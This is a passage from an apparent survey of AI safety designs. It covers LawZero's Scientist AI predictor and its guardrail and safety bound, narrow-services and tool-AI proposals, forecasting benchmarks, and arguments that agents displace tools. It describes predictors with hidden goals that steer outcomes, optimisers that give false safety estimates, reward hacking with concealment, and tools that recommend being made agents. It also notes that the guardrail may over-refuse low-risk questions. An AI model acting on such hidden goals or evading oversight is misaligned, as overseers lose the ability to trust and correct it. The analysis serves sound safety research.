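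This is the fixed-point problem from the previous section. Hudson's remedy was to make two predictors compete. Bengio and colleagues instead use code outside the trained model to choose between fixed points. The code follows written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted harm. If no fixed point exists, the code can choose the value that comes closest to being one. Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

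The scaffold then uses the predictor as a guardrail. The predictor estimates the probability of a harmful event that people have specified in advance, both if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The scaffold compares the two probabilities in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Suppose the event is an attack that floods the valley below the dam, and releasing the answer would raise its probability from 0.1% to 0.3%. The log-odds would rise by 1.10. If the threshold is 0.5, the system withholds the answer, however accurate it is. An answer that made the attack less likely would pass, because only increases count toward the threshold.

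For rare events, the change in log-odds measures how many times more likely the harm becomes. An increase from one in a million to three in a million would also exceed the threshold, so the guardrail could refuse many questions whose answers pose very little absolute risk. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be true of training the predictor, but a deployed system that withholds accurate answers trades some usefulness for safety.

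Fornasiere and colleagues suggest two further restrictions for a public version. Users could ask only about facts, and they could not ask what an agent would do, because someone might ask what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. The second restriction would also block the main use that Hubinger and colleagues proposed, predicting the work of human experts.

### Training without feedback from consequences

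The design's main safeguard is consequence-invariant training, which must not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of people using its answers. This condition applies to the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice of which saved version to keep.

Reinforcement learning on outcomes breaks this condition because the reward depends on what the output led to. Rewarding a predictor for preventing harm would also break it, as would the apparently harmless business practice of keeping whichever version satisfied the most users after release. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but training penalises it only for departing from the posterior, which depends on a dataset fixed in advance. If an answer later changes the world, records of that change can enter only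 the dataset for another training run.

The authors also use this point to reply to the objection that a system trained to minimise its errors might learn to make the world more predictable. A predictor that did so would gain nothing in training.

In the formal version, σ stands for any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in all future coin tosses. A predictor is consequence-invariant if reshuffling the futures throughout a question leaves the answer the same:

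Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step. The probability that it moves up equals the predictor's forecast, as long as the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which one to give. A predictor with a hidden goal of bringing the number to 10 could forecast 0.75 whenever the number is below 10 and 0.25 whenever it is above.

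Swapping up with down and positive with negative leaves the prior unchanged here. An invariant predictor that announces 0.75 at 5 must therefore announce 0.25 at −5, which pushes the number away from 10. The hidden goal requires 0.75 at both, so no invariant predictor can pursue it. However, a predictor that steers the number toward 0 would still be invariant, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. The authors acknowledge this limit and say that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world contains, which they do not analyse.

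The paper shows that the posterior itself is invariant. A half-trained network almost certainly isn't, so the paper requires invariance only of the training process, which must treat every predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike. It describes this requirement as strong and difficult to verify from a system's behaviour. The requirement's exact relation to the informal rule against feedback is still unsettled.

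### The safety bound

Real training stops before it reaches the posterior, and the safety bound concerns the imperfect predictors produced along the way. Under the paper's definition, a predictor is dangerous if running it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. These odds are calculated from the posterior, so a real hazard doesn't count if the data give no reason to expect it.

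Predictors with nearly the same training loss form a loss band. The bound multiplies two quantities:

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band at initialisation, when the network's internal numbers are still random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. (The paper writes them C_bad and R_shell.) If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. If C were a trillion instead, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out.

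The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands is too. The more substantial claim is that C and R are both small, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice.

The claim about R is stronger than it may look, because it requires dangerous predictors to be rare even among the few random networks that predict well. Most random networks are harmless because they predict nothing well, but R also covers the bands with very low loss, which almost no random network reaches.

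Their reason is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot could severely harm 100 healthy users only if its guardrail wrongly approved 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

This number is so small because the errors are treated as independent, an assumption the authors say their theorem does not make. If one predictor in a million had a single flaw that made it underrate psychological harm everywhere, R would be at least one in a million, however many errors the harm required. Correlated errors of this kind are the greatest weakness in the argument for a small R.

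An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument, in which a predictor's errors are a direction in a space with very many dimensions, only a few of which matter for the harm. If 100 out of 10,000 dimensions matter, a random direction has on average 1% of its squared length in them. By the appendix's formula, the chance of 10% or more is below 10⁻³¹³. This assumes that errors are equally likely in every direction. The authors warn that the advantage can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss.

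The case for a small C is that no training signal points toward harm, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. The full argument needs several other conditions:

| Assumption | Grounds or status | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band at initialisation | Harm needs many coordinated errors | One flaw that causes all the errors |
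| Training does not greatly multiply their share | No signal depends on consequences | A chance link between danger and something training favours |
| The training objective is lowest only at the posterior, and covers questions about harm | A requirement on the design | An objective that neglects those questions |
| The prior and the data are neutral | The prior is broad and favours short explanations | Someone who selects data to steer the result |
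| The posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail | Operators must check this for each use | Small permitted risks that add up |
| Withholding an answer is the safe choice | Assumed | An emergency in which silence does harm |

The risks from individual answers could add up quickly. If ten answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.4, all of them would fall below a threshold of 0.5 and be released. If the increases added together, the total of 4.0 would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 5%. The paper suggests giving the whole deployment a risk budget and dividing it among the answers, but leaves the details to future work.

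A simpler result does not require C to be small. With unlimited computing power, the predictor would approach the posterior and be as safe as the posterior is. This does not show that a predictor trained with finite computing power is safe.

### Exclusions and remaining objections

The bound covers only the danger that the predictor itself develops a hidden goal. The authors say it does not cover misuse of an honest predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, agents built around the predictor, hostile queries, or deployments in which several predictors interact. Even an honest, well-calibrated answer could help someone do great harm if the guardrail failed to recognise the danger.

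Another objection is that the network might contain an optimiser with its own aim that behaves well in training and later gives false safety estimates. The authors reply that it would still have to produce the coordinated errors they argue are rare, so the reply is only as strong as the estimates of R and C. They also give the predictor no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over several answers.

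A related worry is that the posterior itself might favor an explanation of the data that includes a hidden malicious agent. This resembles what Hubinger and colleagues called anthropic capture. Bengio and colleagues answer that a predictor can describe such an agent without being one. People could find the agent by inspecting the explanations, and a predictor that gave it a high probability would expect more harm and withhold more answers. A predictor that concealed this probability would be departing from the posterior, and the argument would again depend on how rare such predictors are.

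Zhao and colleagues found that longer-range predictions of safety were less reliable, which gives some reason for caution about the guardrail. They studied existing models, not a Scientist AI, but a guardrail against slow, cumulative harm would need those longer-range predictions to be reliable.

### From predictor to guardrail to agent

LawZero intends to use the predictor first to monitor other companies' agents. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a supportive essay from November 2026, the predictor would estimate how likely an action by a system such as Claude or Gemini is to cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. It also expects the predictor to help researchers by suggesting and assessing hypotheses. LawZero says it is currently researching how to extend the design to agents.

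Such an agent would separate acting from predicting. The scaffold, or another model that nobody has to trust, would propose actions, and the predictor would estimate their effects. The proposal states that the combined system may be an agent even though the predictor is not. It does not yet include a design for such a system. The system would need a safe fallback for when the guardrail rejects an action, because an agent in the middle of a task, such as driving a car, cannot always stop.

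In this plan, LawZero tries to accommodate the economic pressure toward agents, but leaves the safety of the complete agent for later work. A guardrail is useful only if people keep running agents, and LawZero's last step is to build one itself. LawZero accepts that competitive systems may have to search, run code and gather new information. It would let the scaffold do this, provided that the results serve only as evidence for the current question and that training never rewards the predictor for their wider effects.

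In an interview reported by TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio said that the guardrail must also be at least as smart as the agents it monitors. LawZero aimed to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. That could be expensive, because the design calls for training the predictor from scratch instead of adapting an existing language model. The builders would also have to keep such a capable predictor away from anyone who might use it to guide their own agent.

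Bengio has since become more concerned about timing. He told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that recent advances and incidents had led LawZero to shift to research that could have an effect sooner. LawZero now wants to show that a different way of training can avoid reward hacking, in which a system cheats to get its reward and tries to hide the cheating.

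As of December 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published any results from a trained Scientist AI predictor, including any comparison with ordinary language models. Its *Research* page describes one experiment on existing models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers switched off parts of a model's internal activity or added random noise to it while the model processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily detect and locate the disturbance, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. This gives some support to LawZero's concerns about ordinary models, but it isn't evidence that the Scientist AI would work.

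Bengio and colleagues suggest a first comparison that needs fewer resources, in which researchers train an existing language model further on contextualized data with the new objective and check whether it becomes safer or reasons more accurately. To test the bound, they propose training many predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would show that R is not small, but R might not be small even if the search finds none.

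## Building specialised systems and stopping short of general ones

LawZero wants its predictor, the Scientist AI, to assess almost any claim without having goals of its own, so it would still be a general-purpose system. Other researchers want developers to limit scope instead by building many systems that each do one kind of work, and to stop before combining broad ability with independent action.

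### Services, tools and gates

Eric Drexler developed the idea at book length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) while at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Earlier studies had mostly pictured a superintelligent system as the mind of a rational agent, an abstraction that Drexler argued came from idealised models of human decision makers. He began instead with how people produce AI. His slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, set out his reasoning in steps. AI systems come out of research and development, and they perform tasks. Research and development itself consists of tasks, so AI can gradually take it over. Technology then improves with less and less human labour, until AI can do any task people want done, including building a new system for a new purpose.

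Drexler calls these systems services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a contract by noon on a fixed computing budget would qualify, but running a company indefinitely with profit as the only instruction would not. Together, the services would be as general as any single agent, because they could produce a new service for whatever task came up, but none of them would need goals beyond its own task.

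This framework allows for agents. In a passage quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, Drexler describes them as "a class of service-providing products" and denies that progress depends on them. In his slides, he calls the framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and it has no list of forbidden systems. Reviewing it in 2023 in *Reframing Superintelligence: LLMs + 4 Years*, he thought the abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated. The fit is poorest on how services are developed. He had described researchers who define a problem, choose an objective and optimise a system for it, but developers now produce many services by prompting or adapting one general model.

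Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues for what he calls tool AI, systems that people build for a specific purpose and can control. In a CNBC podcast in February 2025, he gave the example of a system that tells people how to cure cancer. He said a self-driving car, which has some agency, also counts as a tool if its makers can give very reliable guarantees that people will stay in control of it. He wants companies to meet safety standards before they sell powerful systems. His distinction therefore depends on control, and it would rule out even a narrow system that nobody could control.

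Anthony Aguirre, who runs the same institute, draws the line more exactly. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay he last revised in March 2025, Aguirre (2023) calls on governments to close the "gates" to AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose all at once, because he sees the danger in that combination. A highly capable protein model or a self-driving car could be allowed because neither is general-purpose. A general model that answers questions but takes few actions might also be allowed, which would leave room for the predictors that Hubinger and Bengio want. The essay's website compares the limit to those that societies already place on nuclear weapons and on bioengineering people.

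*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan for policymakers, has three phases. In the first, countries would adopt laws and institutions strong enough to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They would then build a stable international system of oversight, and finally develop the science needed for transformative AI under human control, including ways of measuring intelligence. The first phase would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can break out of their environment, and systems whose abilities nobody can bound in advance. It would also keep general intelligence below the superhuman level. Developers could still build specialised systems within those limits.

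All these positions assume that people can get most of what they want from AI without general-purpose agents. How much they can get this way depends on how well specialised systems do the work.

### Weather

The leading AI weather models compete mainly with one another. Google ran its newest, WeatherNext 3, on live data alongside ECMWF's AIFS ENS from 1 July to 11 August 2026. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports an average improvement of roughly 10% over AIFS ENS for conditions above the surface in the first week of each forecast. The developers ran this test themselves, and the six weeks included too little rain for firm conclusions about rainfall.

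However, specialised AI has not clearly overtaken older methods. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared two systems that only forecast weather, the AI-based AIFS and ECMWF's physics-based system. The physics-based forecasts were substantially better at every range the researchers examined. Correcting both sets of forecasts for their past errors greatly narrowed the gap, leaving the physics-based system ahead mainly at short range. ECMWF had reported that AIFS outperforms the best physics-based models on many measures, so the ranking seems to depend on the variables and observations chosen.

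In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed forecasting systems that use language models, in weather and several other fields. They concluded that current evidence does not show general-purpose language models extending a series of numbers more accurately than specialised forecasting models do. They also cite an experiment in which researchers removed the language model from several systems for forecasting numerical series, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

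*AgentCaster* (2025), the nearest direct test of general models on weather forecasting, compared language-model agents with human experts. The agents consulted forecast data and mapped tornado risk across the United States. They could request up to 50 soundings (vertical profiles of the atmosphere) a day. The official outlook from the US Storm Prediction Center scored 18.31% on the study's measure of accuracy, while the best agents scored below 10%. Most agents misplaced the centre of the threat by more than 400 km, compared with 182 km for the human forecasters. Newer models may do better, but the gap was large even though the agents had professional data.

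### Proteins and genomes

Shared tests that compare today's general models with specialised ones on proteins and genomes are hard to find. Researchers more often compare specialised models with each other. The main evidence that specialised systems suffice in this area is the performance of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. In a blind contest in 2020, it reached a median accuracy of 92.4 out of 100, close to that of laboratory methods for many proteins.

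AlphaFold 2 solved most of the problem of predicting protein structures, which biologists had worked on for decades, and it did so without general knowledge or any ability to act. That supports Tegmark and Aguirre's claim that narrow systems can deliver major scientific benefits. It does not show whether a current general model could do the same work, or how much of drug development remains once a protein's structure is known. Someone still has to choose the target, design the trials and interpret contradictory results.

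### Forecasting world events

Forecasting world events is a test of general prediction. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a platform where people and programs give probabilities for events such as an election result or a change in the oil price. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, and people took third and fourth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reported that AI systems took the top two places.

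Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised a combined total of more than $15 million. Hindustan Times does not describe the bot's design, but it reports that the AI forecasters on Metaculus are built on the same large language models as other AI products, so Liang's bot was most likely a general model with scaffolding. He could not have trained a large model from scratch on his budget, though he could have fine-tuned an existing one.

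Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI superforecaster as usually a leading general model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. Its author asked one, built by the startup FutureSearch, how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it answered 7%.

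To test how much the scaffolding contributes, Metaculus entered dozens of its own bots in its early 2026 bot tournament. Each ran a general model with the same short prompt, and most also received a summary of recent news. None reached the top 10 of 173 bots, and only one, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, reached the top 20. A similarly simple bot had won a year earlier. The 2026 winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research services in parallel and combined the results of repeated forecasts.

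Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, which covered 39 developers in the previous tournament, likewise concluded that scaffolding matters more once everyone uses a leading model. Developers choose their own methods, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of any one method. The advantage of specialised systems may also be brief. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimated in 2026 that general models were only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

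Researchers have also specialised the model itself. Mantic, a forecasting startup, took OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b and trained it by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 questions, with a reward for putting more probability on what happened. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* gives the result on questions the model had not seen. Its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models tested, on a scale where 0 means answering 50% every time and 100 means perfect foresight. The score is a rescaled logarithmic loss, so it can be converted back into a probability:

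typical probability on the actual outcome = 2^(score/100 − 1)

This gives about 65% before training and 69% after. The gain was 3 points instead of 7 when the model worked without Mantic's research and forecasting tools. Mantic was testing its own system on events that had already happened. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of such analyses, warns that tests on past events are prone to leaks of information from after the forecast date.

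An independent group got similar results with a more recent set of questions. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, an openly available general model, to search for news and forecast each event from several dates before its outcome. They trained it on 1,028 events and tested it on later ones. Their main measure was the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

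| Forecaster | Brier score, Forecast-Dojo questions | Brier score, FutureX questions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| GLM-4.5-Air after training | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model | 0.624 | 0.497 |

Training brought the smaller model level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one set of questions and close to it on the other. Ye and colleagues then gave several models the same articles and let none of them search further. GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer general model without this training, scored 0.612, against 0.628 for the trained forecaster and 0.686 for the original GLM. Terra's lead over the trained forecaster is well within the margin of error. Most of the benefit of training came from judging evidence better, which improved the score by about 0.06. Finding better articles improved it by between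 0.01 and 0.02.

A specialised model can also perform as well as a much larger general one. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes a forecaster with 8 billion parameters that performed on a par with gpt-oss-120b, a general model about fifteen times its size. However, when Ye and colleagues applied the same training method to GLM-4.5-Air, the trained model did better than the original on one of their two sets of questions and worse on the other.

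General models adapted for forecasting now predict nearly as well as the best human forecasters, though how close they come is disputed. In the spring tournament, a combined team of bots scored 1.25 points below a team of professional forecasters, compared with 20 points below in the second quarter of 2025. Chance could explain the 1.25-point gap, but nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests.

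That comparison relies on extrapolating from human forecasts made in 2024, as Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the weakness and planned a new round with people for autumn 2026. Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026) noted that a system could earn a good score on ForecastBench by copying prediction markets. Many of the questions come from these markets, and entrants receive the current market price. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse than that price and none reliably beat it. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months and doesn't necessarily attract the best human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the startups, compares the recent tournament wins to exhibition results.

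A system that wins these contests may not yet be able to do what the earlier proposals require. Hudson's method needs a forecast for each action a user might take. The Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") about a year before Astral Codex Ten's account, and AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The institute is preparing a new test. Forecasts over many years remain largely untested. AI progress is one of the subjects safety researchers most want to ask about, and both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated it.

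### Where specialised systems win

Measured data, a fixed target and easy checking could each explain why specialised systems lead in weather forecasting. Forecasts of world events help to separate these explanations. A Metaculus question has a fixed target, since its rules define exactly what counts as a yes, and the answer is easy to check once the date arrives. Even so, general models, or models adapted from them, lead in forecasting these events. A fixed target and easy checking make it possible to train a specialised forecaster, as both Mantic and Ye and colleagues did, but they don't make a general model unnecessary.

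The larger difference is in the form of the evidence. A weather model predicts temperature, pressure and wind from earlier measurements of the same quantities, which stations and satellites have recorded in a standard form for decades. One question in the Metaculus Cup was whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been passengers on a particular ship, and the evidence for that is in news stories, health bulletins and accounts of other outbreaks. The next question might be about the oil price or a law on data centres. Xu and colleagues find language most useful when a policy announcement or an outbreak report reveals a change before it appears in numerical data.

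Protein structure prediction, like weather forecasting, has a large record of known answers to learn from. AlphaFold 2 learned from a large public collection of structures measured in laboratories, and its input and output both have a standard form. Developers could train it even though checking a new prediction in a laboratory can be slow and expensive, so a large store of checked answers matters more than a cheap way to check new ones.

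Open-ended work has no standard input and no single correct output. For example, a request to find out why a product is failing and fix it is written in ordinary language, and part of the job is deciding what the problem is. A specialised system built for one kind of input cannot process such a request. Forgoing general agents would therefore sacrifice little usefulness in weather forecasting and much more in software development, management or research.

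Developers make specialised systems in two ways. A weather model starts from weather data and does not need a general language model. An event forecaster starts as a general model, which developers then train further or surround with scaffolding. Mantic attributes most of the recent progress in forecasting to better general models. If developers stopped making new general models, weather models could still improve using weather data, but event forecasters would have to rely on existing general models. Ye and colleagues' result suggests that event forecasters might still improve considerably, because further training on one task brought GLM-4.5-Air, released in July 2025, close to a stronger model released the following year.

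### General agents that use specialised tools

Many developers combine general and specialised systems by having a general agent call a specialised model. The agent handles the request and explains the numbers that the specialised model supplies. *AFDBench* (2026) divides weather forecasting this way. Weather models predict the state of the atmosphere, and a language model writes the kind of discussion that US National Weather Service meteorologists produce from such predictions.

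*Zephyrus* (2025) tested a general model as a weather agent that writes code to work with structured data and forecasting tools. With tools, the better of two versions answered 61.2% of questions correctly, against 17% for a model using only text. In its best configuration, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the agent found the right location 90.4% of the time. It was much weaker at writing open-ended weather discussions, with a best score of 0.27, and it failed completely at forecasting the global climate three months ahead. Tools helped most where a specialised program could supply a definite answer.

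Such combinations make it harder to say what a limit on general agents would permit. The weather model is narrow and the language model may be within a government's capability limit, but together they can do things that neither could do alone. Drexler would treat the coordinating agent as one more service if its task had a clear end. Aguirre's three properties would have to be assessed in the assembled system, because testing the components separately would miss the autonomy that scaffolding adds and the skill that tools add.

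A forecasting product has the same ambiguity. FutureSearch's system gives its user only a probability, but it produces this by starting subagents, choosing searches and reading websites. Someone who wanted to permit predictors and forbid agents would have to decide whether these steps count as actions. They affect the world very little if the system can only read. The same scaffold could do much more if its builder let it place bets or send messages. Some forecasting companies already trade on prediction markets.

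### Dangerous tools

Narrow systems can still be dangerous. Biological design tools are specialised models that propose proteins or genetic sequences with a requested property. They could help researchers develop vaccines and treatments, but someone with bad intentions might use the same ability to make a disease more harmful. Such a tool can contribute to a catastrophe without having goals, general knowledge or autonomy, because a person supplies all three. Forecasting systems can also do harm without acting. Hürriyet Daily News quotes a co-founder of the forecasting startup Preseen who is "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better forecasting systems.

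Defenders of specialised systems accept this but argue that loss of control would be worse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists harms that increasingly capable tools could cause, including economic upheaval, war, cyberattacks, biological weapons and oppressive surveillance. It argues that humanity could probably survive these, and that the greater danger is AI that stops being a passive tool and becomes able to disempower humanity permanently. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre compares this kind of AI to a pet tiger, and tools to a chainsaw, which can kill, but only while somebody is using it.

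The reply is strongest on managing the risk. The purpose of a biological design tool is known in advance, so regulators know which experts should examine it, who has a good reason to use it and which outputs deserve extra checks. A general-purpose model may have dangerous abilities in fields where nobody thought to test it. A tool also does not resist when its owner withdraws it, although withdrawing it helps little once copies are public.

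Still, "probably survive" is a judgement about disasters that have never happened, and an engineered pandemic could be as irreversible for its victims as any other catastrophe. The argument gives a reason to restrict general agents first, but not to leave powerful tools unregulated. Tools also do not always have a person in charge of them. A general agent that can call a biological design tool could supply the persistence and planning that previously had to come from a human user, so restricting either one would also reduce the danger from the other.

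Automated AI research is the hardest case for any rule based on scope. A system that only designs and trains better models is narrow, but the models it produces may be general. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit such a system because it improves other AI systems. In Drexler's account, automating AI research produces the full range of services. He expected that people could direct this process without building a single all-purpose agent, whereas *A Narrow Path* treats it as a route to superintelligence that people may be unable to stop.

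## Why agents may displace predictors

In 2012, when neither AI tools nor AI agents could do much general work, Holden Karnofsky argued for tools over agents. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was assessing the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The institute's researchers expected advanced AI to be an agent that maximised some goal, and they wanted to work out in advance how to give it a good one. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that they had overlooked a safer possibility, an AI that gives people information and leaves them to act on it.

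Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that share a first step, in which they calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the data. A tool then displays the answer with its likely results, while an agent carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores them by distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. Programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all existing software, so he thought they could build a very capable AI without ever writing the instruction to carry out its answers.

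Karnofsky's tool does slightly more than a predictor, because it searches for the best action and recommends it. Either way, a person has to read the output and act on it.

Karnofsky had already heard several objections. One was that a tool would need to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He answered that it could work from a fixed set of data and explain what else people should collect, and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. Another was that developers would choose agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that developers in such a hurry would also ignore the institute's theories about safe goals, so the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This may be a good answer to the institute, but it means accepting that agents might displace tools.

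Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, where he renamed the proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". Karnofsky later became more worried about advanced AI. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had once thought the difference between tools and agents might be why experts seemed unconcerned, and that getting to know the field had changed his view.

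### The cost of waiting for a person

The best-known case against tool AIs is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous independent researcher Gwern. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools wherever the job is to act, and that they will also become better at reasoning.

The argument about acting rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If one step takes up a share *h* of the total time, speeding up the other steps can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can at most double the speed, and a competitor without an overseer will get to the trade first.

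Human oversight also slows a job by a larger factor as the software gets faster. Suppose a program needs an hour for its part of a job and a person needs another hour to check it. Removing the check makes the job twice as fast. If a better program needs only six minutes, removing the check cuts the time from 66 minutes to 6, making the job 11 times as fast. A company that had good reason to keep the check with the first program may find the delay much harder to accept with the second.

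People can worsen results as well as delay them. In "advanced chess", where humans team up with chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Gwern reports that by about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and that people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Chess is a favourable case for this argument because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Someone who reviews the design of a drug trial also judges whether the trial is measuring the right thing, and that judgement is still needed when programs get faster.

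Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual circumstances and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents or stop it in places. But the pressure to adopt them remains because people mostly want results rather than advice. For example, a driver using Google Maps would rather already be at the destination.

### Better predictions through action

Gwern considers it more important that agents may also make better predictions, because they can choose their own data, computations and experiments, while a predictor takes whatever it is given. If agents were better only at acting, a cautious society could keep its predictors and accept the delay.

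A system that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose a material fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and we want to know that temperature to the nearest degree. Testing at random temperatures takes on the order of a thousand results. A system that picks its own tests can try 500 first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and finish in about ten. In general, the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε falls from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε). Gwern cites this as a known result for a toy problem. Real problems can seldom be divided neatly in half, and the savings are usually smaller.

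Gwern gives AlphaGo as a practical example. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which let it try tactics and positions that did not appear in the human games. More human games would mostly have repeated what it had already learned.

Gwern counts many things as actions, including how a network selects which parts of an input to focus on and how long to keep computing. By that standard, almost every modern language model is something of an agent. But a model trained only for accuracy can still count as a predictor. This part of the argument shows that good predictors need flexible computation, which advocates of predictors can accept.

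Experiments are hard for predictive models to accommodate, because some information isn't in any dataset until somebody acts to get it. Karnofsky suggested letting the tool propose an experiment and having people run it. How well that works depends on how long the experiment takes. An hour's wait for approval hardly matters to a clinical trial that lasts six months. But if a software test takes a second, almost all the time is spent waiting, and a system that can run the test itself will learn far more in a day.

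Another argument for agents is that they can never be worse than tools. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool can do and sometimes more. Gwern adds the conditions that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is useless, and must operate long enough for the gains from exploring to make up for the losses. This argument compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. The comparison is different for two developers with the same budget, because agents are harder to build, can need much more computing power to train, and may use up data in learning how to make their extra choices. Better performance on a task also doesn't guarantee that people can control the system.

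### Plans that put the tool in charge

Even a tool that takes no actions might recommend that its owner turn it into an agent, as Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal using the resources they control, such as money, energy and social influence. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective. So for almost any goal, the best plan may be to have the tool pursue the goal as an agent, and that plan gets better as the tool becomes more capable.

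This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan could be a complicated scheme that has this as a side effect, or it could get people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. The word "want" in Armstrong's title could mislead, because his basic argument works even if the tool only searches for the most effective plan and has no desire for power.

Some commenters on the post thought that limited requests would avoid the problem. They argued that Google Maps doesn't direct a driver bound for Tunbridge Wells to Timbuktu, and that creating an agent that carries on wouldn't help a tool told to do one finite thing and stop. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains. Both points seem right. A route planner can't recommend that it be given a larger role because it can choose only among roads, but a general planner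 that may recommend anything could recommend this too.

A pure predictor doesn't search for plans, but the argument still applies when users write down several plans and ask for a forecast of each. If one plan is to hand the work over to an AI agent, an accurate predictor may rate it the most likely to succeed. The user can still refuse, but an agent will be put to work if a competitor with the same forecast accepts.

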